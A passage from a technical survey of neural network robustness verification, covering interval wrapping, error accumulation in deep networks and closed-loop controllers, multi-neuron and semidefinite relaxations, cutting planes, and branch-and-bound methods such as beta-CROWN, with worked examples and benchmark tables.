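R = (1/√2)·[[1, 1], [1, −1]].

Applying R twice returns every point to where it started, so the true range of each entry is still [−1, 1] after any even number of layers.

One application turns the square of inputs into a diamond, moving the corner (1, 1) to (√2, 0). Intervals represent the diamond by the smallest upright box around it, which runs from −√2 to √2 in both directions and has twice the area. Both ranges are exact, so no error is visible yet. But the next layer acts on the whole box, including corners that no input can reach, and gives a range of [−2, 2] for each coordinate when the true range is [−1, 1]. The radius of the box grows by a factor of √2 at every layer. After 20 layers it is 1,024, while the true radius is 1.

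This is the wrapping effect, in which a verifier repeatedly encloses a tilted set in an axis-aligned box, and each new box includes points outside the set. Interval propagation takes absolute values at every layer, so positive and negative weights cannot cancel. Back-substituted linear bounds avoid the effect here because they multiply the matrices before taking absolute values. The product of 20 copies of R is the identity matrix, so the bounds are exactly [−1, 1]. Zonotopes are also exact on this example.

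The recursion has the same weakness if it uses row sums. The absolute weights in each row of R add up to √2, so the estimate is again that 20 layers multiply an error by 1,024. R's amplification is exactly 1 when the error is measured by straight-line distance. The derivation works for either kind of distance, so choosing a suitable one can give a much better estimate of how errors grow. This choice does not help a verifier that stores boxes, because the boxes themselves still grow.

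### Loose ranges make the next relaxation looser

The recursion treats δ_l as a fixed number, but in bound propagation δ_l depends on the errors from earlier layers, because they widen the input ranges and so make each relaxation looser.

For a ReLU whose input s lies in the range [−r, r], the upper line is 0.5·s + r/2. If earlier errors widen the range by e at both ends and also raise the upper bound on s by e, the slope of 0.5 alone would raise the bound on the neuron's output by e/2. But the wider range also raises the line by e/2, so the output bound rises by the full e.

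Feedback can also make stable neurons look unstable. For example, if we add a ReLU to each layer R and shift all the values by 10, the layer computes ReLU(R(x − c) + c) with c = (10, 10). When the inputs lie within 1 of c, the true values always stay between about 8.6 and 11.4, so no ReLU changes its input. But the interval radius reaches 11.3 at the seventh layer, which gives the neurons there an input range of about [−1.3, 21.3]. A verifier that takes its ranges from intervals must then relax these neurons with an upper line that rises up to 1.24 above the ReLU. Computing the ranges by back-substitution at every layer keeps all the neurons stable and the bounds exact. The faster variant of back-substitution, which takes its hidden ranges from intervals, can therefore lose more precision as networks get deeper.

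*DualApp* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured this build-up in a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two sigmoids each, and two outputs. The input ranges of the first hidden layer were exact, those of the second were 15% and 21% too wide, and the output ranges were 72% too wide. Choosing tighter lines for the four sigmoids reduced the excess in the second layer only slightly, to 14% and 17%, but reduced it to 49% at one output.

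Wu and colleagues' tool, DualApp, also runs sample inputs through the network to estimate each neuron's true range. It uses the estimate to decide where the lines should be tight, and the wider, guaranteed range to keep them sound. They compared the largest perturbations that DualApp and an older verifier, RobustVerifier, could certify on convolutional networks for handwritten digits. DualApp's were 11% larger with four layers, 17% with five, 19% with six and 67% with eight. One would expect this pattern if errors compound, although the improvement over the best competing tool was much smaller, between 2% and 19%. The sampling also took time, and DualApp needed 34 seconds on the eight-layer network, compared with about 12 for the other tools.

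In *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) compared two verifiers, VeriNet and DeepCert, that use different rules for choosing the lines. VeriNet certified larger perturbations on 13 of 20 networks and DeepCert on the other seven. To find out why, they recorded the range of every hidden neuron in two networks with five hidden layers, one on which VeriNet had done better and one on which DeepCert had. In both, the more successful verifier had mostly narrower ranges in the later layers, and its advantage tended to grow with depth.

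They also showed that minimising the area at each neuron can loosen the output bounds in networks with sigmoids. In a network with two sigmoids, the property required the difference between two outputs to stay positive. Lines that enclosed the smallest area around each sigmoid gave a range of [−0.079, 6.073] for this difference, so the proof failed. Tangents at the ends of each input range enclosed a much larger area but gave [0.177, 5.817], so the proof succeeded. In the recursion, reducing each neuron's own error helps only if the remaining errors do not combine into a larger error at the output.

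In some networks, all weights after the first layer are non-negative, and the first-layer weights on each input variable share one sign. Every neuron in such a network reaches its largest value at the same input point. Zhang and colleagues prove that for these networks, choosing lines that preserve each neuron's exact output range gives the tightest possible linear bounds on the whole network.

### What depth can do to linear bounds

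Networks with non-negative weights also allow exact statements about depth. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) studies linear bounds with parallel upper and lower lines and input ranges taken from intervals. In one family of networks, every layer has d neurons and no bias, and every weight equals 1/d^p. Each row of weights therefore sums to d^(1−p), which is the amplification α.

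Only the first layer adds error. Its outputs cannot be negative, and neither can any later weighted sum, so all later ReLUs are stable. If each input can vary by ε, the first layer's error is at most ε·α/2, and after m layers the error in the lower bound is at most ε·α^m/2. If p is above 1, α is below 1 and the error approaches zero as layers are added. If p is below 1 and ε is larger than 1/√d, Tang proves that the average error over random test points eventually exceeds any limit. For d = 100 and ε = 0.2, the error after three layers is at most 0.0001 when p is 1.5 (α = 0.1) and at most 100 when p is 0.5 (α = 10).

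The network's output grows by the same factor as this error, so the error stays the same size relative to the output, however many layers follow. Amplification makes a proof fail when the error grows faster than the margin. This happens in the wrapping example, where the error grows but the true range does not.

Tang also shows that carrying linear bounds through more layers can make them looser. For any number B, there is a network in which linear bounds carried all the way back to the input are looser by at least B than linear bounds that stop at a box partway through.

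This can happen in the small network, where parallel lines give the lower bound y ≥ x1 ≥ −1 and intervals give the exact value, 0. If y then passes through a chain of k neurons that each multiply their input by 10 and apply a ReLU, interval ranges show that these ReLUs are stable, so the verifier leaves them exact. Carrying linear bounds back to the input gives a lower bound of −10^k on the chain's output, but stopping at the box after the first layer of ReLUs gives 0, because that box excludes negative values.

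Tang's algorithm limits this error by also computing interval bounds at each layer and keeping whichever bounds are tighter. The theorem shows that such networks exist, but not how often trained networks behave this way.

Intervals have a more basic limit. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true property about those points that interval propagation cannot prove. That property depends on the network, so a network could still have intervals precise enough to prove one particular property. Their stronger result for networks with one hidden layer rules this out for robustness on certain sets of points. For any radius below 1, they constructed a finite set of points, at least 2 apart, for which no such network has an interval proof of robustness at that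 radius around every point.

### Controllers that act at every time step

A network that controls a vehicle runs again and again. At each time step it reads the current state, such as position and speed, and issues a command, and the vehicle moves to a new state that becomes the next input. A proof of safety has to cover the reachable set, which contains every state the system can be in at a given time. The errors follow the same recursion, with time steps in place of layers:

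e_(t+1) ≤ δ + α·e_t.

Here α is the amplification of the controller and the vehicle together over one step. Over many steps, even a small network becomes equivalent to a very deep one. Over 500 steps, α = 0.99 limits the total error to about 99 times δ, while α = 1.01 allows more than 14,000 times δ.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of an annual competition for verifying systems controlled by neural networks. In one of its 12 benchmarks, a controller balances a pole on a cart, giving a new command every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 steps in total. Of the four tools that took part, only CORA reported a proof, after shrinking the range of starting states to 40% of its original width in each dimension. The organisers suggest that the frequent control steps may make the bounds more conservative. The controllers in the competition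 have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, so network size does not explain the difficulty.

A spacecraft docking benchmark also remained unsolved. Simulated trajectories looked stable, but CORA's reachable set "explodes over time". Another tool, JuliaReach, succeeded only after halving the range of starting velocities. The organisers attribute the difficulty to the benchmark's unusual nonlinear safety condition. CORA's growing set suggests that accumulated error was also an obstacle, at least for that tool.

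The controller strongly affects how hard verification is. In a navigation benchmark, a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds. The organisers supplied a standard controller and a more robust one trained on whole sets of states. CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting to verify the standard controller, but only 2.3 seconds for the robust one. CROWN-Reach, which extends CROWN-style bounds to control systems, had to divide the starting states into 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one. JuliaReach could verify only the robust one. Sasaki and colleagues did not measure amplification, but a controller that reacts less sharply to small changes in state would produce this pattern.

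The choice between boxes and bounds that keep dependencies also arises in verifying control systems. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) offers both in a tool called CLIPPER. Its default method, interval propagation through time, computes a new box of states at every time step and discards any relation between the state variables or between one step and the next. If these bounds are too loose, CLIPPER instead carries linear bounds across the time steps, back to the starting state. It still uses the boxes from the first pass to set the range of each relaxation, so loose boxes still lead to loose relaxations.

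Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 tasks from the 2025 competition, simplified so that time advances in discrete steps. It certified the property in six of the eight tasks where it holds, and computed reachable sets for the four where it is false. CORA, the next best tool, handled eight tasks, and CLIPPER handled all of those too.

But CORA was faster on the tasks in which a vehicle turns. It verified a steering task in 13 seconds, where CLIPPER took 79, and two navigation tasks in 265 and 7 seconds, where CLIPPER took 865 and 106. Akinwande and colleagues think wrapping is the likely reason. CLIPPER reports each reachable set as an upright box, which fits badly once the set has rotated, while CORA's zonotopes can turn with it. CLIPPER makes up for the lost precision by splitting the problem into more pieces, which takes time.

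CLIPPER can make these splits at an intermediate time step as well as at the start. With the number of pieces fixed at 96, allowing intermediate splits reduced the volume of the final reachable set by a factor of 1.4 on one benchmark and 1.7 on another. The computation took 25% and 15% longer, respectively.

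## Tighter bounds without splitting the problem

When a bound is too loose, a verifier can split the problem, as CLIPPER does, or apply a tighter relaxation to the whole problem. Tighter relaxations take more computing time, and for some networks part of the error remains no matter how long the verifier runs.

### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

Intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds relax each ReLU separately, limiting its output z using only its own input s and the range [l, u] of s. The tightest convex relaxation of this kind is the triangle that approximate star sets use. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that no such method can give tighter bounds than a linear program that uses the triangle at every neuron and takes every l and u from linear programs of the same kind. They call this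 limit the convex relaxation barrier. Alpha-CROWN can give tighter bounds than a linear program whose ranges are looser, but it cannot pass this limit.

In the small network, the limit is 3, the same bound that the upper lines gave. The graph of the ReLU on [−2, 2] includes the points (−2, 0) and (2, 2), so every convex relaxation must include the line segment between them. Every such relaxation therefore allows both ReLUs to return 1.5 at the input (1, 0). Narrower ranges would tighten the bound, but [−2, 2] is already the exact range of each ReLU's input.

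Salman and colleagues measured how much the limit matters in practice. They solved two linear programs for every hidden neuron, to find its lowest and highest possible input, and then one more for each wrong label. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes and used more than 22 years of processor time.

For ten handwritten digits, the smallest perturbation at which an attack (a search for counterexamples) succeeded was larger than the largest one this method could certify. It was 1.5 to 5 times larger on networks trained normally or against attacks, and less than 1.5 times larger on networks trained to suit linear relaxations. For ten CIFAR-10 photographs, it was 1.5 to 2 times larger.

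A weak attack could explain part of such a gap, so the comparison with an exact mixed-integer solver is more informative. The table gives the share of test digits that a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons misclassifies under some perturbation. The exact solver had an hour per image, and the table gives a range where it ran out of time.

| Training and ε | Exact solver | Upper limit from the best triangle relaxation | Upper limit from fast bound propagation |
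|---|---|---|---|
| Against attacks, 0.03 | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Against attacks, 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To suit relaxations, 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

In all three rows, solving the relaxation exactly closed less than half of the gap between fast bound propagation and the exact solver's upper limit.

### Relaxing neurons jointly

The triangle loses information because it considers each neuron's range alone. In the small network, let s1 = x1 + x2 and s2 = x1 − x2. Either can reach 2, but not both at once. The pairs (s1, s2) fill the diamond |s1| + |s2| ≤ 2, which has half the area of the square formed by the two separate ranges. On this diamond, the outputs z1 and z2 satisfy

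z1 + z2 ≤ 1 + (s1 + s2)/2.

The right-hand side equals 1 + x1, so y is at most 2. This is the exact maximum, and it proves that y stays below 2.5.

An inequality that constrains several neurons jointly in this way is called a multi-neuron relaxation. It helps only if the verifier has information about how the neurons' inputs depend on each other. Salman and colleagues prove that when the verifier has only a separate range for each input, applying the triangle relaxation to each neuron individually already gives the tightest convex relaxation of a whole ReLU layer.

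The amount of computation grows quickly with the size of the group. A group of k unstable ReLUs has up to 2^k activation patterns, and the relaxation has to cover all of them. The number of possible groups grows too. A layer with 100 unstable neurons contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, avoid most of this work by relaxing only two or three selected neurons jointly and all the others separately. For a group of d neurons, they look for bounds of the form

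ε1·(z1 − m1·s1) + … + εd·(zd − md·sd) ≤ t,

where each m is the slope of that neuron's upper or lower line and each ε is −1, 0 or 1, with at least two of them non-zero. There are 3^d − 2d − 1 ways to choose the ε values: 4 for a pair, 20 for a triple and 72 for a group of four.

The joint bound on the small network has this form, with both ε values equal to 1, both slopes 0.5 and t = 1. To find t, the method bounds the left-hand side for each activation pattern of the selected neurons and keeps the largest bound. Here the left-hand side is x1 when both neurons are active, x2 or −x2 when only one is, and −x1 when neither is. None of these can exceed 1, whereas the separate upper lines only give t = 2. The method considers cases to find the inequality, but it does not split the verification problem.

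To select the neurons, Shmuel and Katz adapted a rule that verifiers use to decide which neuron to split. It scores every unstable neuron by its estimated effect on the output bounds, then takes the highest-scoring neurons from the layer with the highest total. In their worked example, the output must stay above zero, but DeepPoly gives a lower bound of −0.15. Eight joint bounds on one pair of neurons raise it to 0.1. Twelve joint bounds spread over both hidden layers give the same result.

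They added the method to Marabou, a widely used verifier, and ran 344 robustness queries on fully connected digit classifiers, with a limit of 235 minutes each. Marabou solved 202 queries with DeepPoly alone, 301 with the partial joint bounds, and 94 with joint bounds for nearly all neurons. The largest difference was on a network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where Marabou solved 33, 98 and 0 of 100 queries, respectively.

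More joint bounds worked better on one network, which contained products and a softmax. The full version solved all 36 queries on it, and the partial version solved 29. Shmuel and Katz wrote the full version for the comparison, so a specialised tool might do better than the full version's 94. On easy queries, plain DeepPoly was usually faster because its bounds were already tight enough.

### An error that joint relaxation cannot remove

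Relaxing an entire layer jointly does not always give exact bounds, however much computing time is allowed. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved this in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* for the tightest possible layer-by-layer relaxation, which takes the convex hull (the smallest convex set that contains all the true values) of each layer's inputs and outputs. For any input region and any number T, there is a ReLU network on which this relaxation is wrong by at least T.

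A simplified version of their example shows why. Take one input x between −1 and 1, and let the first layer compute p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(−x). The rest of the network computes

|p − 0.5| + |q − 0.5|,

which it can do with ReLUs because |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). Either p or q is always zero, so one of the two terms is always 0.5 and the output never falls below 0.5. But x = 1 gives (p, q) = (1, 0) and x = −1 gives (0, 1), so any convex set that contains both also contains the midpoint (0.5, 0.5), where the output would be 0. The later layers receive that convex set, and nothing in their own constraints can remove the midpoint. The relaxation's lower bound is therefore at most 0.

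Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 raises the error to at least 500. The true output grows by the same factor, but Mao and colleagues also prove that the error can be arbitrarily large relative to the output.

Relaxing several consecutive layers together does not solve the problem unless the relaxation covers the whole network. If it covers only a fixed fraction of the layers, one can separate the two halves of the example with layers that copy their inputs unchanged, adding enough of them that no group of jointly relaxed layers reaches from one half to the other. Mao and colleagues checked all their proofs with the proof assistant Lean. Their theorems establish that bad networks exist, but not how large the error is on typical trained networks.

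Rewriting the network can restore exact bounds. Mao and colleagues append layers that clip the output to its true range, which leaves the network's output unchanged but removes impossible values from the relaxation. This is not useful as an algorithm because it requires knowing the true range in advance, but it shows that every continuous piecewise linear function can be computed by some network that a joint relaxation bounds exactly. Relaxing one neuron at a time cannot achieve this even for the maximum of two inputs.

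The function max(x1, x2) can be written as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. A relaxation that also relates the ReLU's output to x2 can use ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, which gives the exact maximum of 1. The network has only one unstable neuron, so a method that groups only unstable neurons with each other would not tighten the bound here.

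The other way to restore exactness is to split the problem by dividing the input region into pieces whose images remain convex at every layer.

### Cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear inequality that removes part of a relaxation without excluding any values the real network can produce. The joint bound z1 + z2 ≤ 1 + x1 is one example. Most multi-neuron relaxations produce only cuts within a layer or between neighbouring layers. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extended bound propagation to cuts that combine values from any layers. These cuts can also include the variables a from the mixed-integer formulation, which record whether each neuron is active.

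Their verifier, GCP-CROWN, gives each cut a multiplier β that cannot be negative. In the small network, the cut guarantees that 1 + x1 − z1 − z2 is never negative, so adding β times this amount to y gives a valid upper bound:

y ≤ z1 + z2 + β·(1 + x1 − z1 − z2).

For β between 0 and 1, replacing z1 and z2 by their usual upper lines turns this into y ≤ x1 + 2 − β, which is at most 3 − β. With β = 0, the verifier ignores the cut and gets 3. With β = 1, it gets the exact value 2. Any β above 0.5 is enough to prove the property. Every non-negative β gives a sound bound, so a graphics processor can tune the multipliers and the slopes α together by gradient steps, without a linear-programming solver.

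The cuts come from a commercial mixed-integer solver. Zhang and colleagues switch off its case splitting so that it only searches for cuts, and they run it on ordinary processors. Meanwhile, the graphics processor runs branch-and-bound and adds new cuts as they arrive.

On 100 properties of a small CIFAR-10 network, GCP-CROWN averaged 2,581 cases and 4 seconds per property, while beta-CROWN, the same verifier without cuts, averaged 208,018 cases and 118 seconds. Most of the time saved came from three properties on which beta-CROWN ran out of time. Each counted as a full hour, so together they account for 108 of its 118 seconds. On a harder set of 30 properties, GCP-CROWN proved 23 and beta-CROWN's competition entry proved 11.

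A general-purpose solver has trouble producing cuts for large networks. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) presents BICCOS, which gets cuts from the verifier's search instead. Suppose the search has proved that no violation occurs while neuron 1 is active and neuron 2 is inactive. Any remaining violation must then satisfy a1 ≤ a2, where a1 and a2 are 1 if the corresponding neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. The verifier can use this inequality in every other case. Such a cut may remove real behaviour of the network, but only behaviour that the verifier has already proved safe. BICCOS solved benchmarks that were too large for earlier cutting-plane methods.

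### Semidefinite relaxations

Separate ranges for each input value describe a box exactly but fit an l2 ball poorly. The ball contains every input within a straight-line distance ρ of a given one, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others. With n input values, the corners of the smallest box around the ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 28 times as far for a digit image of 784 pixels.

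Semidefinite relaxations can represent such limits on sums of squares. A ReLU's input s and output z satisfy z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and z·(z − s) = 0. The relaxation replaces each product of two values with a new variable, arranges these variables in a matrix and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. A matrix of actual products always meets this requirement. Because the matrix can link every neuron to every other, it keeps dependencies that are lost when each neuron is relaxed separately with a triangle. But for n neurons the matrix has n² entries, and the computing time grows roughly as n³.

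*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this relaxation to derive a linear bound that takes little compute and has one extra parameter per layer. The bound keeps the slopes from ordinary bound propagation and shrinks the constant term. For a ball of radius ρ centred on zero, the usual constant is ρ times the sum of the upper lines' slopes. *SDP-CROWN* replaces that sum with the square root of the sum of the squared slopes.

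If the small network's inputs fill the disc of radius 1 instead of the square, the pairs (s1, s2) fill a disc of radius √2, and the maximum of y is still 2. Both upper lines have slope 0.5, so the usual constant is √2, which gives y ≤ x1 + 1.41 ≤ 2.41. SDP-CROWN's constant is √2·√(0.25 + 0.25) = 1, which gives y ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2, the exact maximum. With n equal slopes, the constant shrinks by a factor of √n. Chiu and colleagues prove that this is the largest possible improvement for a single ReLU layer on a ball centred on zero.

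They tested it on a small fully connected network, using 200 handwritten digits and ρ = 1. An attack showed that at most 54% of the images could be certified.

| Method | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-CROWN | 1.5% | 1.2 seconds |
| Best triangle relaxation | 9% | 75 seconds |
| SDP-CROWN | 32.5% | 2.5 seconds |
| GCP-CROWN, with case splits | 41% | 173 seconds |
| Full semidefinite relaxation | 53% | about 18 minutes |

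The full semidefinite relaxation settled almost every image, but it was too slow for the larger networks. On a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 neurons, SDP-CROWN certified 63.5% of the images in 73 seconds each, while alpha-CROWN certified 2.5% in 47 seconds each. Multiplying the amplifications of all the layers certified 47.5% in about a second. This crude method did well because Chiu and colleagues had retrained all the networks to keep amplification low, which also favours SDP-CROWN.

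The case for semidefinite relaxation is weaker for boxes. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, an older semidefinite verifier certified 43.4% of images on a robustly trained digit network and took more than 20 hours per image. GCP-CROWN, which also splits cases, certified 72% in 20 seconds.

### Geometric and functional loss

SDP-CROWN becomes much less precise on networks trained without a limit on amplification. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces this to two kinds of error. Geometric loss occurs when the verifier encloses the values entering a ReLU layer in a set that is too large. Functional loss occurs when the linear bound is looser than necessary over that set.

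In the small network, the error of 1 arises entirely because the verifier encloses the diamond of possible pairs (s1, s2) in a square. The verifier's linear bound is as tight as any bound over the whole square can be.

Functional loss can remain even after the set shrinks. Suppose the possible pairs (s1, s2) fill a triangle with corners (−1, −1), (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the verifier needs an upper bound on z1 + z2, whose true maximum is 3. Since s1 and s2 each range over [−1, 3], the usual bound is 0.75·(s1 + s2) + 1.5, which reaches 3.75 on the triangle. With these slopes, the constant cannot shrink even if the verifier uses the exact triangle, because the bound already equals the true value, 0, at (−1, −1). Changing both slopes to 0.6 allows a constant of 1.2, which lowers the bound's maximum on the triangle to exactly 3.

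SDP-CROWN has both kinds of loss. It encloses each layer's values in an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the neurons. The next layer's weights usually tilt that ellipsoid, so the verifier has to enclose it in a new ellipsoid aligned with the neurons, which is the wrapping effect again. SDP-CROWN also takes its slopes from alpha-CROWN, which chooses them for a box rather than an ellipsoid.

The new method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, keeps the tilted set. It describes the values entering a layer as Wx + b, where x lies in the ellipsoid from the previous layer. This description is exact at the first layer, and at later layers the only geometric loss comes from earlier approximations. The method also tunes the slopes freely to reduce functional loss.

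Doing this directly would require keeping a large, dense matrix positive semidefinite at every step. Chiu and colleagues instead require that, after rescaling, each diagonal entry be at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. This condition is stricter but easier to check, and every symmetric matrix that meets it is positive semidefinite, so the bounds remain sound. In a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter at each position of an image, two inputs interact only if some filter window contains both. Most matrix entries are therefore zero, and the graphics processor can skip them.

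The table shows certified accuracy and average time per image on five networks trained without a limit on amplification. BICCOS had up to 150 seconds per image and could split cases, while the other two methods did not split.

| Network | Limit from attacks | BICCOS | Original SDP-CROWN | Affine-image SDP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, normal training | 98% | 30.5% (112 s) | 42% (8 s) | 69% (10 s) |
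| Digits, trained against attacks | 98.5% | 3.5% (147 s) | 33% (8 s) | 90.5% (4 s) |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 75.5% | 25% (104 s) | 34.5% (7 s) | 51.5% (21 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 63.5% | 13.5% (123 s) | 9% (8 s) | 39.5% (25 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 53% | 13.5% (116 s) | 14.5% (7 s) | 37.5% (21 s) |

The gains over the best earlier method range from 17 to 57.5 percentage points. On the CIFAR-10 networks, the new method took about three times as much computing time as the original SDP-CROWN. In these runs, Chiu and colleagues kept the tilted set only at the first layer. On networks trained for low amplification, where the upright enclosure was already nearly tight, the improvement over the original was only 2 to 11.5 points.

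They also tested the changes separately by comparing average lower bounds on the classification margin. Freeing the slopes tightened the original method's bounds, and keeping the tilted set tightened them further. The advantage grew with the size of the perturbation.

All these experiments used l2 balls. Chiu and colleagues also derive a version for boxes, but the size of its gains is still unknown. Even for balls, certified accuracy on the three CIFAR-10 networks is still 15.5 to 24 points below the upper limit found by attacks. Adding case splits reduces this gap to between 11 and 14.5 points, at 40 to 49 seconds per image.

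## Splitting the problem and approximating again

Relaxations are tighter over narrower ranges, so when a bound is too loose, a verifier can split the problem and approximate each part again. Branch-and-bound splits only the parts whose bounds are still too loose, so the computing time goes to the difficult ones.

### The algorithm

The verifier keeps a list of open cases, which at the start contains only the whole input region. It then repeats these steps:

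1. Take a case from the list and compute a sound upper bound on the output.
2. If the bound is below the threshold, the property holds for this case, and the verifier drops it.
3. Otherwise, run the real network on one or more inputs from the case. If one of them violates the property, stop and report it as a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, split the case into two smaller ones that together cover it, and add both to the list.

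If the list becomes empty, the verifier has proved the property. If time runs out first, the answer is "unknown".

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that several earlier verifiers, including Reluplex, are special cases of this scheme. These verifiers differ in how they compute bounds, what they split and which open case they take next. The order of cases matters mainly when the property is false, because a good order can lead to a counterexample early, while a proof has to settle every case.

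The method is sound because every input in the region belongs to at least one final case, and each final case has a sound bound below the threshold. A poor choice of split wastes time but cannot produce a false proof. Each split replaces one open case with two, so a proof with k splits has k + 1 final cases and takes 2k + 1 bound computations.

### Fixing neurons in the small network

One way to split the problem is to fix an unstable neuron as active in one case and inactive in the other. In the small network, the property to verify is that y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) stays below 2.5, but the linear bound on the whole square is 3. Fixing a neuron removes the need to relax it, and any neuron not yet fixed keeps its upper line, 0.5·s + 1.

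| Case | Linear bound on y | Largest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | x1 + 2 | 3 | split on x1 + x2 |
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 1 | 2 | proved |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 | 3 | split on x1 − x2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 | proved |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 | proved |

The proof takes five bound computations and has three final cases. The hand calculation needed four cases because it separated the two patterns in which x1 + x2 is negative. Branch-and-bound can leave them together because the relaxation is already tight enough there.

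After fixing every unstable neuron, the verifier has only a linear program left to solve. Branch-and-bound is therefore complete for ReLU networks if it branches by fixing neurons and solves these linear programs exactly. In the worst case, it must solve 2^n of them for n unstable neurons.

### Splitting the input region

The verifier can instead cut the input region into smaller boxes. This narrows the range of every ReLU's input, which makes the upper lines tighter even though the neurons remain unstable. Halving the range of x1 twice is enough for the small network:

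| Range of x1 | Input range of each ReLU | Linear bound on y | Largest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [−2, 2] | x1 + 2 | 3 | split at 0 |
| [−1, 0] | [−2, 1] | (2·x1 + 4)/3 | 1.33 | proved |
| [0, 1] | [−1, 2] | (4·x1 + 4)/3 | 2.67 | split at 0.5 |
| [0, 0.5] | [−1, 1.5] | 1.2·x1 + 1.2 | 1.8 | proved |
| [0.5, 1] | [−0.5, 2] | 1.6·x1 + 0.8 | 2.4 | proved |

This also takes five bound computations, but the number now depends on the margin. If x1 lies in [1 − h, 1], each ReLU's input ranges over [−h, 2], and the bound on y exceeds the true maximum of 2 by

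2h/(2 + h).

Suppose the threshold is 2.1 instead of 2.5, so the margin is 0.1. The excess is then small enough only if h is below about 0.105. Repeated halving towards x1 = 1 gives bounds of 3, 2.67, 2.4, 2.22, 2.12 and 2.06, the last when h is 0.0625. This takes five splits and eleven bound computations. Fixing neurons still takes five bound computations, because its final bounds are all exactly 2.

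If the property were that y is at most 2, the margin would be zero and halving would never finish, because the excess is positive for every h above zero. Halving the inputs is therefore not complete, although it eventually settles any property with a positive margin as long as the verifier also tests an input from each piece.

### Few inputs or many

The number of inputs largely determines whether splitting inputs or splitting ReLUs works better. Halving each input's range once gives 32 boxes for an aircraft network with five inputs, but 2^784 boxes for an image of a handwritten digit with 784 pixels. Few problems require halving every input, but halving the range of one pixel out of 784 usually changes the bound very little. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) considers only ReLU splits for this reason.

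Input splits have advantages when there are few inputs. Bunel and colleagues point out that a smaller box tightens the ranges in every layer, whereas fixing a neuron does not easily tighten the ranges in the layers before it. Each piece of a split is also a box that contains inputs, but fixing neurons can create cases that no input satisfies, and the verifier may spend time on them before detecting that they are empty.

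Both kinds of split suit graphics processors, which can bound many cases at once. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that the verifier can process tens of thousands of input boxes simultaneously. Because of this, computing many loose, fast bounds can be better than computing a few precise ones.

### Adding split constraints to bound propagation

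When a verifier fixes a neuron as active, it should use two facts: the neuron returns its input, and that input is not negative. Ordinary bound propagation uses only the first. Suppose the property for the small network also requires a lower bound on y. With both neurons active, y equals 2·x1, so ordinary bound propagation gives a lower bound of −2 on the square. Using the second fact raises that bound to 0, because x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both at least 0, which means x1 is too.

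A linear program could include these constraints directly, but solving one for every case is slow. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, add them to bound propagation through multipliers, as GCP-CROWN later did for cutting planes. For the lower bound in this case,

y ≥ 2·x1 − β1·(x1 + x2) − β2·(x1 − x2),

where β1 and β2 cannot be negative. The inequality holds because the verifier subtracts only quantities that are non-negative in this case. With both multipliers at 0, the bound is −2. With both at 1, the right-hand side is exactly 0. A verifier without multipliers would be stuck at −2, with no neuron left to split.

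In a deeper network, when back-substitution reaches a layer with fixed neurons, the verifier adds or subtracts β times each fixed neuron's input, depending on the neuron's phase and on whether it is computing an upper or a lower bound. As in GCP-CROWN, it tunes the multipliers β and the slopes α together by gradient steps.

The multipliers can also expose impossible cases. If x1 ranged only from 0.5 to 1, the two neurons could not both be inactive, since their inputs add up to 2·x1. A verifier that tried this case anyway could write

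y ≤ 0 − β·(x1 + x2) − β·(x1 − x2) = −2β·x1 ≤ −β.

The upper bound falls without limit as β grows, which proves that the case contains no inputs.

Wang and colleagues report that beta-CROWN with branch-and-bound was up to a thousand times faster than branch-and-bound with linear programs on a common set of CIFAR-10 problems. If the user stops the search early, the loosest bound among the remaining cases is still a sound bound for the whole region.

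### Choosing the next split

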